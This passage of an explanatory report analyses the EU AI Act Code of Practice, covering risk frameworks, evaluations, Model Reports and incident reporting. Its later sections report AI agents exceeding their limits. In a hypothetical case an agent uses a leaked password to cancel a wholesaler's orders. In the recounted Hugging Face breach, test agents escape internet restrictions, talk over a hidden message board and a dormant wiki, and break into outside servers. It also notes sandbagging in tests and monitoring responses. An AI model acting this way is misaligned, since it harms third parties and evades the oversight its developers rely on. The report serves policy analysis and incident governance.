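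| Safeguards for each tier | A general list that is not matched to the tiers | A recommended security level for each critical threshold, with other safeguards chosen later |
| Forecast of the next tier | None | None |

The missing forecasts are unlikely to be an oversight, since METR (2025) included them in an early template for a Framework, alongside the tiers and safeguards. OpenAI and Google may have given theirs to the AI Office but kept them from the public because a forecast reveals something about a company's plans. That would be allowed, but outsiders still cannot tell whether the safeguards will be ready in time.

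OpenAI's lack of manipulation tiers is harder to defend, because harmful manipulation is one of the four risks for which the Code does not let a company replace tiers with something else. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release works better than testing before it. This is plausible, because an influence campaign involves many accounts and real audiences that are difficult to reproduce in a test. Even so, unless the unredacted Framework contains manipulation tiers, OpenAI appears to fall short of Commitment 4.

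OpenAI says only that it "may" run its lighter tests, which is a smaller problem of the same kind. The Code requires these tests at the chosen trigger points, so reserving the right to run them is not yet a commitment. Companies understandably use cautious wording in a document that a regulator can enforce, but that wording also makes the document almost impossible to violate.

### Who decides what risk is acceptable?

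Each company sets its own limits, so the hypothetical developer could have chosen 30% instead of 20% for its top hacking tier and passed comfortably. A developer knows roughly what its next model will be able to do and loses money if the model fails.

Real criteria are often less precise than a percentage. OpenAI's middle tier for cyberattacks covers models that give "substantial capability uplift" to small organisations. The company decides whether a model has reached a tier by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. The GovAI post points out that Google's two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons differ only in whether the harm would be "significant" or "severe", and that Google does not explain how the two differ in practice. When OpenAI revised its voluntary policy in 2025, *OpenAI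 rewrote its Preparedness Framework* made the same complaint about safeguards, finding it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

Vague criteria can also lead a company to be more cautious. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. A company with a strict numerical limit might have waited until a model reached that limit.

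Google's criteria raise a different difficulty because they partly depend on what its competitors release. Google DeepMind reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if another public model is similarly capable and has few safeguards. This may well be true of a single release, but if five companies each justify weak safeguards by citing the other four, criminals can choose among five poorly protected models.

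The Code allows this kind of argument in one place, where it exempts a model from the security commitment if a more capable one is already available for anyone to download. The decision to release a model, however, depends on the risks "stemming from the model", and a competitor's carelessness does not make those risks acceptable. The AI Office would have good grounds to reject a justification that relied mainly on comparison with a competitor.

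The main reply to the worry about self-chosen limits is that a signatory has to defend them to an authority that can disagree. If the Office asked the hypothetical developer why its limit was 20%, it might produce a study in which amateurs using models that scored below 20% did no better at breaking into test networks than amateurs without them. Officials could check the study and repeat it. If the developer could say only that 20% seemed reasonable to its staff, the Office would have a specific weakness to pursue.

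The Office is also the only body that can compare companies properly, because it has the unredacted Framework of every signatory with a systemic-risk model. If two developers require strong safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of hacking ability and a third waits until a much higher level, the third will need to explain why. The Code supports such comparisons because it commits signatories to a "state-of-the-art" Framework and recognises that reducing risk will often require at least the best current methods.

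A signatory's Framework offers more assurance than the voluntary policies did. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic can change its policy at any time, so "the central principle is trust". A signatory can also change its Framework at any time, but it has to give the AI Office the new version and the reasons for the change within days. If a company raised its limit from 20% to 30% a month before a launch, it would have to explain why in the changelog.

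The reply depends on the Office's willingness to use what it receives. To fine a company over a lenient limit, the Commission would have to show a breach of Article 55 without an official number to compare the limit with. Officials would be arguing about hacking or biology with the people who built the model. Outside experts could help, but as CSET complained, the Code requires companies to publish so little that the public can seldom examine the criteria or the reasons for them.

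## How do model evaluations become the documents that the AI Office receives?

A company's Framework contains its rules for all its models. The Model Report explains to the AI Office how the company applied those rules to one model, and much of the evidence comes from model evaluations. Suppose the developer from the earlier compute example tests whether its new model would help someone make a biological weapon. The results will go into several documents with different readers.

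### Designing the test

Commitment 3 requires the developer to analyse each systemic risk. The developer must gather information that does not depend on the model, such as records of past attacks and interviews with biologists. It must also evaluate the model, work out how harm could occur, estimate how likely and severe that harm would be, and keep monitoring the model after release. The estimate can be a probability or a word such as "moderate".

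In the developer's scenario, a person with a biology degree but no specialist training tries to produce a known virus. To test it, the developer runs an uplift study, which measures how much better people do with the model than without it. It recruits 60 biology graduates, gives them all internet access, and gives half of them the model as well. Each graduate plans a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. Experts score the plans out of 100 without knowing which graduates had the model. The graduates without the model average 31 points and those with it average 44, a gain of 13. Under the developer's Framework, a gain of 20 would require stronger safeguards.

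Appendix 3 of the chapter by Samwald and colleagues requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the situation tested. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 21 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average gain runs from about 2 to 24 points, so the true gain could be above the limit. With four times as many participants and the same average gain, the interval would shrink to about 8 to 18 points. The smaller study therefore gives the developer weak grounds for claiming that the model is below the limit, while the larger study gives fairly good grounds.

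External validity means that the result is a good guide to what would happen outside the test. Many people who can write a plan for making a virus would fail to make one in a laboratory, so a test based on written plans can overstate the risk. It can also understate the risk, because a real attacker might work with the model for months instead of an afternoon. The developer should document these differences. For reproducibility, it also needs to keep the prompts, settings and scoring rules so that someone else can repeat the study.

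The Code also requires open-ended testing, so one study is not enough. Biologists would explore the model freely and look for abilities that the study was not designed to find.

### Bringing out the model's full ability

A commercial chatbot refuses many questions about dangerous biology, so if the graduates used the ordinary product, the study would measure its refusals as well as its knowledge. The developer therefore gives them a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse. It tests the safeguards separately by having people try to defeat them. The Model Report compares the risk when the safeguards are in place with the risk when people can use the model's full ability.

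The Code calls this work elicitation and sets two minimum standards for it. Testers must be at least as good at getting help from the model as the attackers in the scenario, and they must give the model the kind of tools it will have when customers use it. They must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms because it recognises a test.

The evaluation team needs people who understand biology and people who understand language models. The Code's examples of suitable qualifications are a PhD or equivalent experience, having developed a widely used or peer-reviewed evaluation method, and three years of relevant work. The team also needs enough computing power to repeat tests, engineers to fix faulty tools, and enough time. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of an adequate period for most risks and methods.

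In its August 2025 example of a Framework, METR put the rules on teams, resources and rigour under a separate heading on evaluation standards. Evaluators can cite a written standard when a product manager wants results quickly.

### When must outsiders test the model?

Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluations but does not mention outside evaluators. The Code normally requires signatories to involve them for each systemic risk. These evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and secure ways of handling information. They must also be independent of the developer in their finances, operations and management.

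It is unclear how much of an evaluator's income can come from a developer before the evaluator becomes dependent on it, and the Code sets no limit. A biosecurity firm that earns 5% of its income from the developer can afford to write a critical report and lose the contract, but one that earns 80% probably can't. By June 2026, signatories had been choosing evaluators for most of a year. That month the AI Office was still seeking advice on evaluators' independence and qualifications, for an online workshop planned for 15 July, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

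A developer may go without outside evaluators if its model is as safe as one it has already assessed, an exemption discussed below. It may also do so if it searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint anyone qualified. It must then treat the lack of outside testing as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The developer in the example would struggle to do that, since its estimate already exceeds its own limit. A developer must also justify the absence of outside evaluators in its Model Report, which makes it riskier to offer terms that no good evaluator would accept.

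Evaluators often get much less than 20 days. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. In that time, testers can use existing methods to find obvious problems, but they usually can't design a new test or repeat one that failed. The paper describes 20 days as a requirement of the Code, but the Code gives that period only as an example. A developer that allowed one week would still have to explain why that was enough.

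Charnock and colleagues also propose three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only question the model and read its answers, though the model may be a helpful-only version. At the middle level, they can see some of its internal workings and train it further on their own data. At the highest, they have full access to its internals. In the biological test, evaluators with middle-level access could test whether an attacker could make the model more dangerous by training it on specialist papers.

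The paper matches these levels to the Code's definition of "appropriate" measures, which covers best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. The AI Office has not adopted this scheme. The lowest level looks too low for a full assessment because the Code requires evaluations that are at least state of the art. With deeper access, an evaluator could leak secrets or learn how to defeat the safeguards. Companies can limit those risks by having evaluators work on company premises or through a controlled connection.

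### What goes into the Model Report

Under Commitment 7, the developer must give the AI Office:

- a description of the model, how the company trained it, how people are expected to use it, and how it is meant to behave, including its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation);
- the reasons why the company considers the risks acceptable, the safety margins, the conditions that would undermine those reasons, and an account of how the company made the decision;
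- the results and methods of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each;
- the access, time and other resources that internal and external evaluators had;
- the safety and security measures, with the limitations of the safety measures;
- any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, and the reasons for choosing those evaluators;
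- plans for developing the model over the next six months, and any discovery that changes the wider risks, such as a much more efficient way to train models.

Officials can use the random samples to check the developer's interpretation. In the biological test, they might read five conversations and find that the graduates asked poor questions or that a tool kept crashing. The Office can then ask for a larger sample.

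Some items are much vaguer. The report must describe how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, but Charnock, Moreno and colleagues point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that the Code does not specify what information to give. They suggest including how long the model works without human guidance and what share of its changes to training software a human expert reviews. Without such details, a lenient reader could accept "we use the model for coding" as a sufficient description.

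Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail where their size and capacity make that necessary.

### Who reads which document?

The Model Report is easy to confuse with several other documents about the same model:

| Document | Who sees it | What it contains about the biological test |
|---|---|---|
| Model Report | The AI Office, without having to ask | Methods, results, samples and the reasons for release |
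| Detailed evaluation file | The AI Office, on request | A fuller account of the test and its results |
| Model Documentation Form | The AI Office and national authorities on request, and downstream firms for the items meant for them | Nothing |
| System card | The public | Whatever the company chooses to publish |
| Published summary of the Model Report | The public, where publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk | A high-level result and a description of the safeguards |
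| Summary of training content | The public | Nothing |

The Model Documentation Form, a template in the Code's transparency chapter, covers licences, design, training data, computing resources and energy. The European Commission's version marks who may see each item. For the model in the compute example, the AI Office could learn that training took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, national authorities would get only the order of magnitude, and downstream firms would get no figure. Signatories must record the information the template lists, but they don't have to use the template itself.

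A system card is a technical report that a developer publishes about a model, usually at launch. The Code does not require system cards by name, but a good one could serve as the published summary of a Model Report. The developer may omit from the public summary commercial secrets and details that would weaken its safeguards if published, but it must leave them in the Model Report itself.

The developer must keep the detailed evaluation file and earlier versions of the Model Documentation for at least ten years after the model enters the market. It must keep records of serious incidents for at least five years. The Code sets no separate period for the Model Report or records of key decisions, but a company that deleted them after a year or two would find it hard to defend the release later.

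### From notification to the first update

The following calendar carries the model from the compute example through its first release. It uses the weekdays of 2027 and ignores public holidays.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer approves the training plan and can foresee crossing 10^25 FLOP |
| 15 March | Last day to notify the Commission |
| 12 April | Last day to confirm the Framework, if the developer notified on 15 March |
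| 19 April | Last day to give the AI Office access to a Framework confirmed on 12 April |
| 10 May to 4 June | Internal and external evaluators test the model for 20 business days |
| 18 June | The executives approve the Model Report |
| 22 June | The model enters the EU market, and the AI Office must have access to the report |
| 17 September | The executives approve an updated report covering a new laboratory-planning tool |
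| 20 September | Customers get the tool |
| 24 September | Last day to give the AI Office the updated report |

If pretraining starts on 22 March and takes 33 days, the developer has about two weeks for post-training before the evaluators begin. Its product team will want to keep improving the model during the evaluation, but if it does, the evaluators may be testing a different version from the one customers receive.

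The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the release and may receive it only on launch day. If the Office considers a developer that is running late to be acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim report on 22 June and the full one by 13 July, 15 business days later. The interim report must contain the reasons for proceeding and any information about changes in the wider risks. Officials could therefore lack the full test results for the model's first three weeks on sale.

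Because the developer is changing the model deliberately, it must reassess the risks and complete the September update to its report before customers get the tool. If the change comes from outside, for example because a researcher finds a way around the safeguards, the developer must update the report "within a reasonable amount of time". In both cases, it has five business days after approving the update to share it with the AI Office.

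If the model is still among the developer's most capable, another update is due within six months. The developer can skip that update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe.

A company may also change its safeguards after release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked so that people could use the model for other work. Loosening such a block can help both legitimate researchers and attackers. The Code treats versions with different safeguards as versions of the same model, so a company would need to reassess the risk and update the Model Report before materially loosening its safeguards.

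Developers can learn more from actual use than from the original test. At the signatories' meeting in July 2026, the AI Office presented ways to support risk assessment with data on how customers use a model, CADE reported. The developer in the example might find that thousands of biology students use its new tool and that a few accounts keep asking about the same dangerous virus.

### The work behind the report

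The developer needs an evidence log, though the Code does not prescribe software or a filing system for it. Each entry would identify the exact version of the model, the instructions and tools it had, who ran the test, how they scored it, and any results they left out. If the graduates have 1,200 conversations with the model, the log has to hold all of them, because the developer can't draw a random sample for the AI Office from an incomplete set.

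Version control matters most in the last weeks. Suppose that on 9 June the research team gives the model another round of post-training to improve its planning. The biologists finished on 4 June, so they tested an older version. The evaluation lead could repeat part of the study and, if the scores rise, run all of it again. She should have the authority to mark the old results as out of date without asking the product team.

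The people who performed the tests should check that the report describes their results correctly before executives approve it. A report counts as "confirmed" once it has all the approvals that the company's own rules require, and the company then has five business days to send an update to the AI Office. If an executive leaves an update unsigned for a month, the AI Office therefore receives it later, although the duty to update within a reasonable time limits how long she can wait.

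Lawyers then review the wording and can catch real problems. For example, a biologist might write that the model gives graduates "material help", which is also the name of a risk tier in the Framework. A lawyer should ask whether she meant the tier. If she did, the developer needs stronger safeguards. If she meant only that the graduates did better with the model, the report should give the 13-point gain and the range of 2 to 24.

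A worse review would keep the 13 points and delete the range. The sentence would still be accurate, but the AI Office would no longer see that the true gain might exceed the limit. Keeping each draft, with a note of who changed it and why, would let the Chief Risk Officer find such an edit before the report goes out.

### Models as safe as one already assessed

Developers release many models that are smaller or cheaper than their best one. The Code requires less work for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Developers compare the two models separately for each risk, so a new model could qualify for the reduced requirements on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks.

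A reference model must either have gone through the full assessment and had its Model Report submitted to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025. In both cases, the company must know the model well and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions. First, the company can foresee no materially different way for the model to cause the harm. Second, the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially raise the risk. Third, the company knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards or access to new tools, that would materially increase the risk.

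The company can then omit external evaluation for that risk, and it does not have to offer independent evaluators free access after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company also does not have to provide the six-monthly updates or the published summary. It must still write a Model Report and justify the comparison there. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

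Anthropic has published reasoning of this kind. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the model shows no new concerning alignment properties and is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed. The card for Claude Sonnet 5 compares that model's ability to automate AI research with that of Claude Mythos 5 and reports that it scored lower on every automated test. The Sonnet comparison is closer to what the Code requires because it covers a specific capability, and a model can be weaker overall but better at biology. Safeguards also matter, because a model with Fable 5's knowledge of biology but without its blocks would not be similarly safe.

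The exemption saves evaluators' time for the models that need it most, but small increases can add up. If each of five models scores one point higher than the one before, every increase may look negligible even though the last model scores four points above the first. A company can avoid this by comparing every new model with the original reference model, and the AI Office could reasonably insist on it.

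### What can outsiders check in a system card?

Anthropic's cards are among the more detailed, so they make a fair comparison with the Code's list. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tested whether the model could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to make a novel chemical or biological weapon, and concluded that it could not. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines the public evidence and finds that conclusion probably correct, but criticises how Anthropic reached it.

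| Item in a Model Report | What the public evidence showed | What outsiders could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | Heavy reliance on expert judgment, possibly from fewer than ten people, with three assessing help with chemical weapons | Whether more experts would have agreed |
| Elicitation | Two hours of tool use, a GPU and one million tokens for an automated biology task | Whether a larger budget would have raised the score |
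| External evaluation | Outside review for several other risks, but none disclosed for this one | Whether the AI Office received an outside assessment |

The reviewers estimate that the human participants in the automated biology task had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. The prices they cite suggest a somewhat larger gap. A million tokens cost $50, while two to three hours of a specialist's time at $150 to $250 an hour cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much. The model also had a GPU and tools, which may explain the lower estimate. A real attacker could afford more than $50, so the concern about elicitation is reasonable.

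Anthropic may have kept its commitment under the Code even though it disclosed no outside assessment for chemical and biological risks. An evaluator might have reported privately, or Anthropic might have relied on an exception. The card does not show whether either happened, but the AI Office should be able to tell from the Model Report.

In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that METR's external tests were consistent with the company's own finding on automated AI research. Anthropic says it holds its judgment on biological weapons "with some uncertainty". It also raised its assessment of alignment risk from very low to low after recent incidents. The Code allows estimates in words, so "low" may be acceptable. Outsiders can see that the company has become more worried, but not what probability it assigns to the risk.

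A developer's filters can also keep outside evaluators from testing the model itself. When evaluators ran benchmarks on Fable 5, the model never received the prompts that Anthropic's filters flagged. The developer interface returned a refusal, and in Anthropic's own apps an older model answered, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories, unless the exemption applies, to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

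Researchers without such access can still study the documents. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* examined how transparent and verifiable the card was and compared it with earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It did not evaluate the models.

The card that Simula studied, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, also has a public changelog. Two days after publication, Anthropic corrected figures labelled with the wrong model's name and credited an outside organisation for its part in a biological test. Model Report updates also need a changelog, but it is not normally public.

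### Did GPT-5 meet the documentation duties?

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began to apply. According to *OpenAI's EU AI Act Statement Skips Training Data*, the news outlet Euractiv reported that month that the model appeared to lack a summary of its training content and a copyright policy. Uuk covered the concerns in *The EU AI Act Newsletter* in September.

The complaint about the training summary was the stronger of the two, because that summary has to be public. Article 53 also requires a company to have a copyright policy, but the Code only encourages signatories to publish a summary of it, so a company may have a policy that isn't on its website. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025) found that OpenAI and Google had given only very brief descriptions of the training data for GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Outsiders could not judge GPT-5's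 technical documentation or any Model Report, because those documents are not public.

OpenAI's best defence would have been that GPT-5 was not a new model. If it came from the same pretraining run as a model already on the market before 2 August 2025, OpenAI could have until August 2027 to comply. Outsiders did not know enough about GPT-5's training to tell whether it did. OpenAI could not rely on having signed the Code, because the Act requires the training summary separately and the Code's chapters do not cover it. The Commission could not fine anyone before August 2026.

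Tech Policy Press reported in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published a training data summary that followed the Commission's template (*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*). The Commission also questioned whether leading companies were meeting this requirement, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*.

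OpenAI published two training-content summaries just before enforcement began. The first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July. GPT-5.2 had come out in December 2025, so its summary seems to have appeared more than seven months after the model. The legal duty had already applied for a year, so the timing suggests that OpenAI acted because of the prospect of fines.

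After enforcement began, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found a published summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Luna is the base model for Sol, OpenAI may not have to publish a second summary. As with GPT-5, outsiders would need to know how OpenAI built the model to tell whether a summary is missing.

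## When must an incident be reported, and how does a company find out in time?

Article 55(1)(c) of the Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay". The Act doesn't set a number of days. Signatories of the Code accept fixed deadlines under Commitment 9, but a company that has not signed, such as Meta, must judge for itself how much delay is undue.

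### What counts as a serious incident?

Under Article 3(49), quoted in DLA Piper (2025), an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" is serious if it directly or indirectly causes a harm listed in the Act. The law firm noted that many of the terms are vague or undefined, and that industry had criticised the confusion. For example, the definition doesn't specify how much damage makes harm to property "serious".

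The definition is also an awkward fit for model developers, because it refers to AI systems while Article 55 concerns models. A model usually does harm only after someone has connected it to an interface or tools, which makes it part of a system. If a chatbot gives advice that kills someone, the chatbot is the system that malfunctioned, and the developer of the underlying model can report the death. The definition is harder to apply when someone steals a copy of a model's parameters, because no system has malfunctioned, even though the theft is among the events that would worry a developer most.

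The Act's preamble is broader. Under *Recital 115*, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the duty arises if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Under the Code, the test is similarly whether the involvement of a signatory's model led to the harm, directly or indirectly.

The Commission has given more help to makers of high-risk systems than to model developers. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) describes the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents, released for consultation in September 2025. That guidance concerns a separate reporting duty in Article 73. Model developers can use its interpretation of the shared definition, but they have to work out for themselves how a definition about systems applies to a model.

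### The deadlines and the reports

Under Measure 9.3 of the Code, the deadline for the initial report depends on the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's parameters | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
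| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting deadlines run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. Other deadlines in the chapter are in business days but these are not, so weekends presumably count.

A company has twice as long to report a death as a cyberattack. This is probably because a quick warning can limit an attack that is spreading to other companies, while finding out whether a chatbot contributed to a death may take time.

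Cybersecurity breaches, which have the five-day deadline, are not on the Act's own list of harms. For signatories, the better reading seems to be that breaches are reportable even if they cause no listed harm, because the Code would hardly give them their own, shorter deadline if most of them did not count. But the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority if the two conflict, so a lawyer could argue that a breach is reportable only if it also causes a listed harm, such as serious damage to property. That argument could matter in a dispute over a fine, since the Commission can fine a company only for infringing the Act.

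The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. It also describes the company's response and any action the company recommends to the authorities. If the company doesn't know something yet, it says so in the report.

Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. An incident counts as resolved when the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to address any related systemic risk. Within 60 days of resolution, the company must send a final report that adds a root cause analysis, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed.

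The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The template's fields follow the Code's list. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the template has no field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final.

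### From an alert to a filing

Signatories to the Code commit to looking for incidents beyond their own monitoring, in sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell customers, users and others how to report problems to the company or to the authorities.

OpenAI describes its process for handling incidents in its Frontier Governance Framework. The company may first learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff then decide whether it is an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams need to know. A response team contains the problem and investigates its cause, scope and impact. The company also assesses whether the law requires a report and, if so, gathers the information and files the report.

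A company with a five-day deadline cannot wait until its investigation is over to decide whether it must report an incident, although reporting comes last in OpenAI's description. A lawyer should join at triage, with authority to treat an event as reportable while the facts are still uncertain. Someone senior must approve the filing, with a deputy to cover weekends.

OpenAI keeps a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents, some of which may also be reportable. Many companies would divide the work this way, but a model that breaks into a computer is both a security problem and a case of model misbehaviour. If each team thinks the other is handling the incident, the company may never check whether it is reportable.

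Under the Code, companies should also keep records before anything goes wrong. According to the European Commission's text, the relevant information is often scattered and may have been lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident.

### A break-in at a wholesaler

By autumn 2027, the hypothetical developer's model has been on the EU market for several months. A purchasing firm uses it as an agent to order medical supplies. On Friday 1 October, the agent finds that a Belgian wholesaler has run out of an item. It uses a password someone had left online to get into the wholesaler's ordering system, and cancels other customers' orders to free up stock.

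On Monday 4 October, the wholesaler complains to the developer's support desk and names the model. A support worker files the complaint as a billing dispute. On Thursday, a security engineer comes across the complaint, compares the wholesaler's records with the developer's logs and finds that the agent was responsible. That afternoon, the incident lead classifies the event as a serious cybersecurity breach.

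If the developer became aware on Thursday 7 October, its initial report is due by Tuesday 12 October. But the Code does not specify whose knowledge counts as the company's, so the AI Office could argue that the complaint made the company aware on Monday, and the deadline would then be Saturday 9 October. A cautious developer would file on Friday 8 October and record that it does not yet know how many orders the agent cancelled.

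The lawyer reviewing the report asks whether cancelled orders amount to serious harm under the Act. That depends on what happened to the customers, which nobody knows yet. She approves the report anyway, because the company might not find out before the deadline.

After a filing on 8 October, the first update is due by 5 November. On 19 November, the developer finishes compensating the customers and introduces a control that stops agents from using passwords they find online. These steps resolve the incident, so the final report is due by 18 January 2028.

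Suppose, though, that on 20 October the wholesaler reports that a patient died after a delivery failed to arrive. Read literally, the ten-day deadline for a death runs from when the developer learned of its model's involvement, so it expired on 17 October, before the developer knew anyone had died. The developer would be sensible to tell the AI Office at once instead of waiting for the November update.

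The developer normally deletes its agents' detailed logs after 14 days, so the engineer had until 15 October to look at them. If the complaint had stayed with the billing team for another two weeks, the developer could have reported the break-in but not explained it. The developer could avoid this risk by automatically preserving the logs whenever someone names the model in a complaint.

### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face breach

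OpenAI gave its account of the July break-in at Hugging Face on 26 August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report. The main events were:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of internet access that the tests did not allow |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a cybersecurity test and find the message board, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
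| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that someone has gained administrator-level control of an internal software service. They take it offline and later rebuild it |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume, and agents regain internet access the next day |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion. OpenAI contacts it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
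| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

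OpenAI detected the warning signs but didn't act on them adequately. Its staff or monitoring tools noticed something wrong in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. The responders on 27 June knew about the message board, but eight days later the leaders of the incident response did not know it existed or understand why it mattered. OpenAI concedes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

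If OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, its initial report under the five-day rule was due by 25 July. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* confirms that OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but the accounts do not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether the notification was on time.

OpenAI arguably also had a reportable incident two weeks earlier. By 5 July its responders had evidence that someone had taken over one of its services. If that was a serious cybersecurity breach and the responders knew the agents were responsible, a report was due by 10 July, the day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. The argument isn't especially strong, because the damage so far was internal and OpenAI could repair it. Still, writing the report might have helped, because someone would have had to describe the chain of events and might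 have come across what the other team saw in May.

Outsiders know less about these early failures than about the attack itself. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to independently analyse only the events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The explanation of why the May and June warnings went no further therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

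### How OpenAI reorganized its incident response

OpenAI is adding a procedure for misaligned model behaviour to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The procedure will define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may pause a test, isolate a system, notify affected parties or approve a restart.

OpenAI has also expanded its automated monitoring of agents' actions and reasoning. The monitors should alert security and research staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. The company expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false. It is also developing a way to stop a test automatically when nobody answers.

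OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made that estimate. The rule about pausing may be more important, because on 27 June people received an alert, investigated it, found that the activity was real and let the test continue. Under the new rule, OpenAI would expect them to stop the test.

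OpenAI's governance framework covers when to tell a regulator, which is not among the decisions the company lists for the new procedure. The people who pause a test therefore still need a reliable way to bring in the people who file reports.

### Anthropic's test runs, a German wiki and RubyGems

Anthropic reviewed its own test runs after the Hugging Face breach. Both Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing before release (Sabin, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). On 31 July, senior Commission officials said in response to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, 2026).

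The Code's deadlines start when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident. A company that searches its old test runs, as Anthropic did, may therefore find incidents that it has to report within days, while a company that never looks can claim that it was unaware. The commitment to keep track of incidents should prevent this, but the AI Office would have to show that the company's search was inadequate.

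Two further OpenAI incidents became public in September. In the first, agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki, which they used to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks and kept quiet while it dealt with the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had classed the wiki incident as misalignment, similar to cases it had already shared, but handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident. A spokesperson said the legal team had not discouraged an investigation.

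The other incident became public on 11 September, when independent security researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. A Commission spokesperson told the news outlet Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had not filed a formal incident report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

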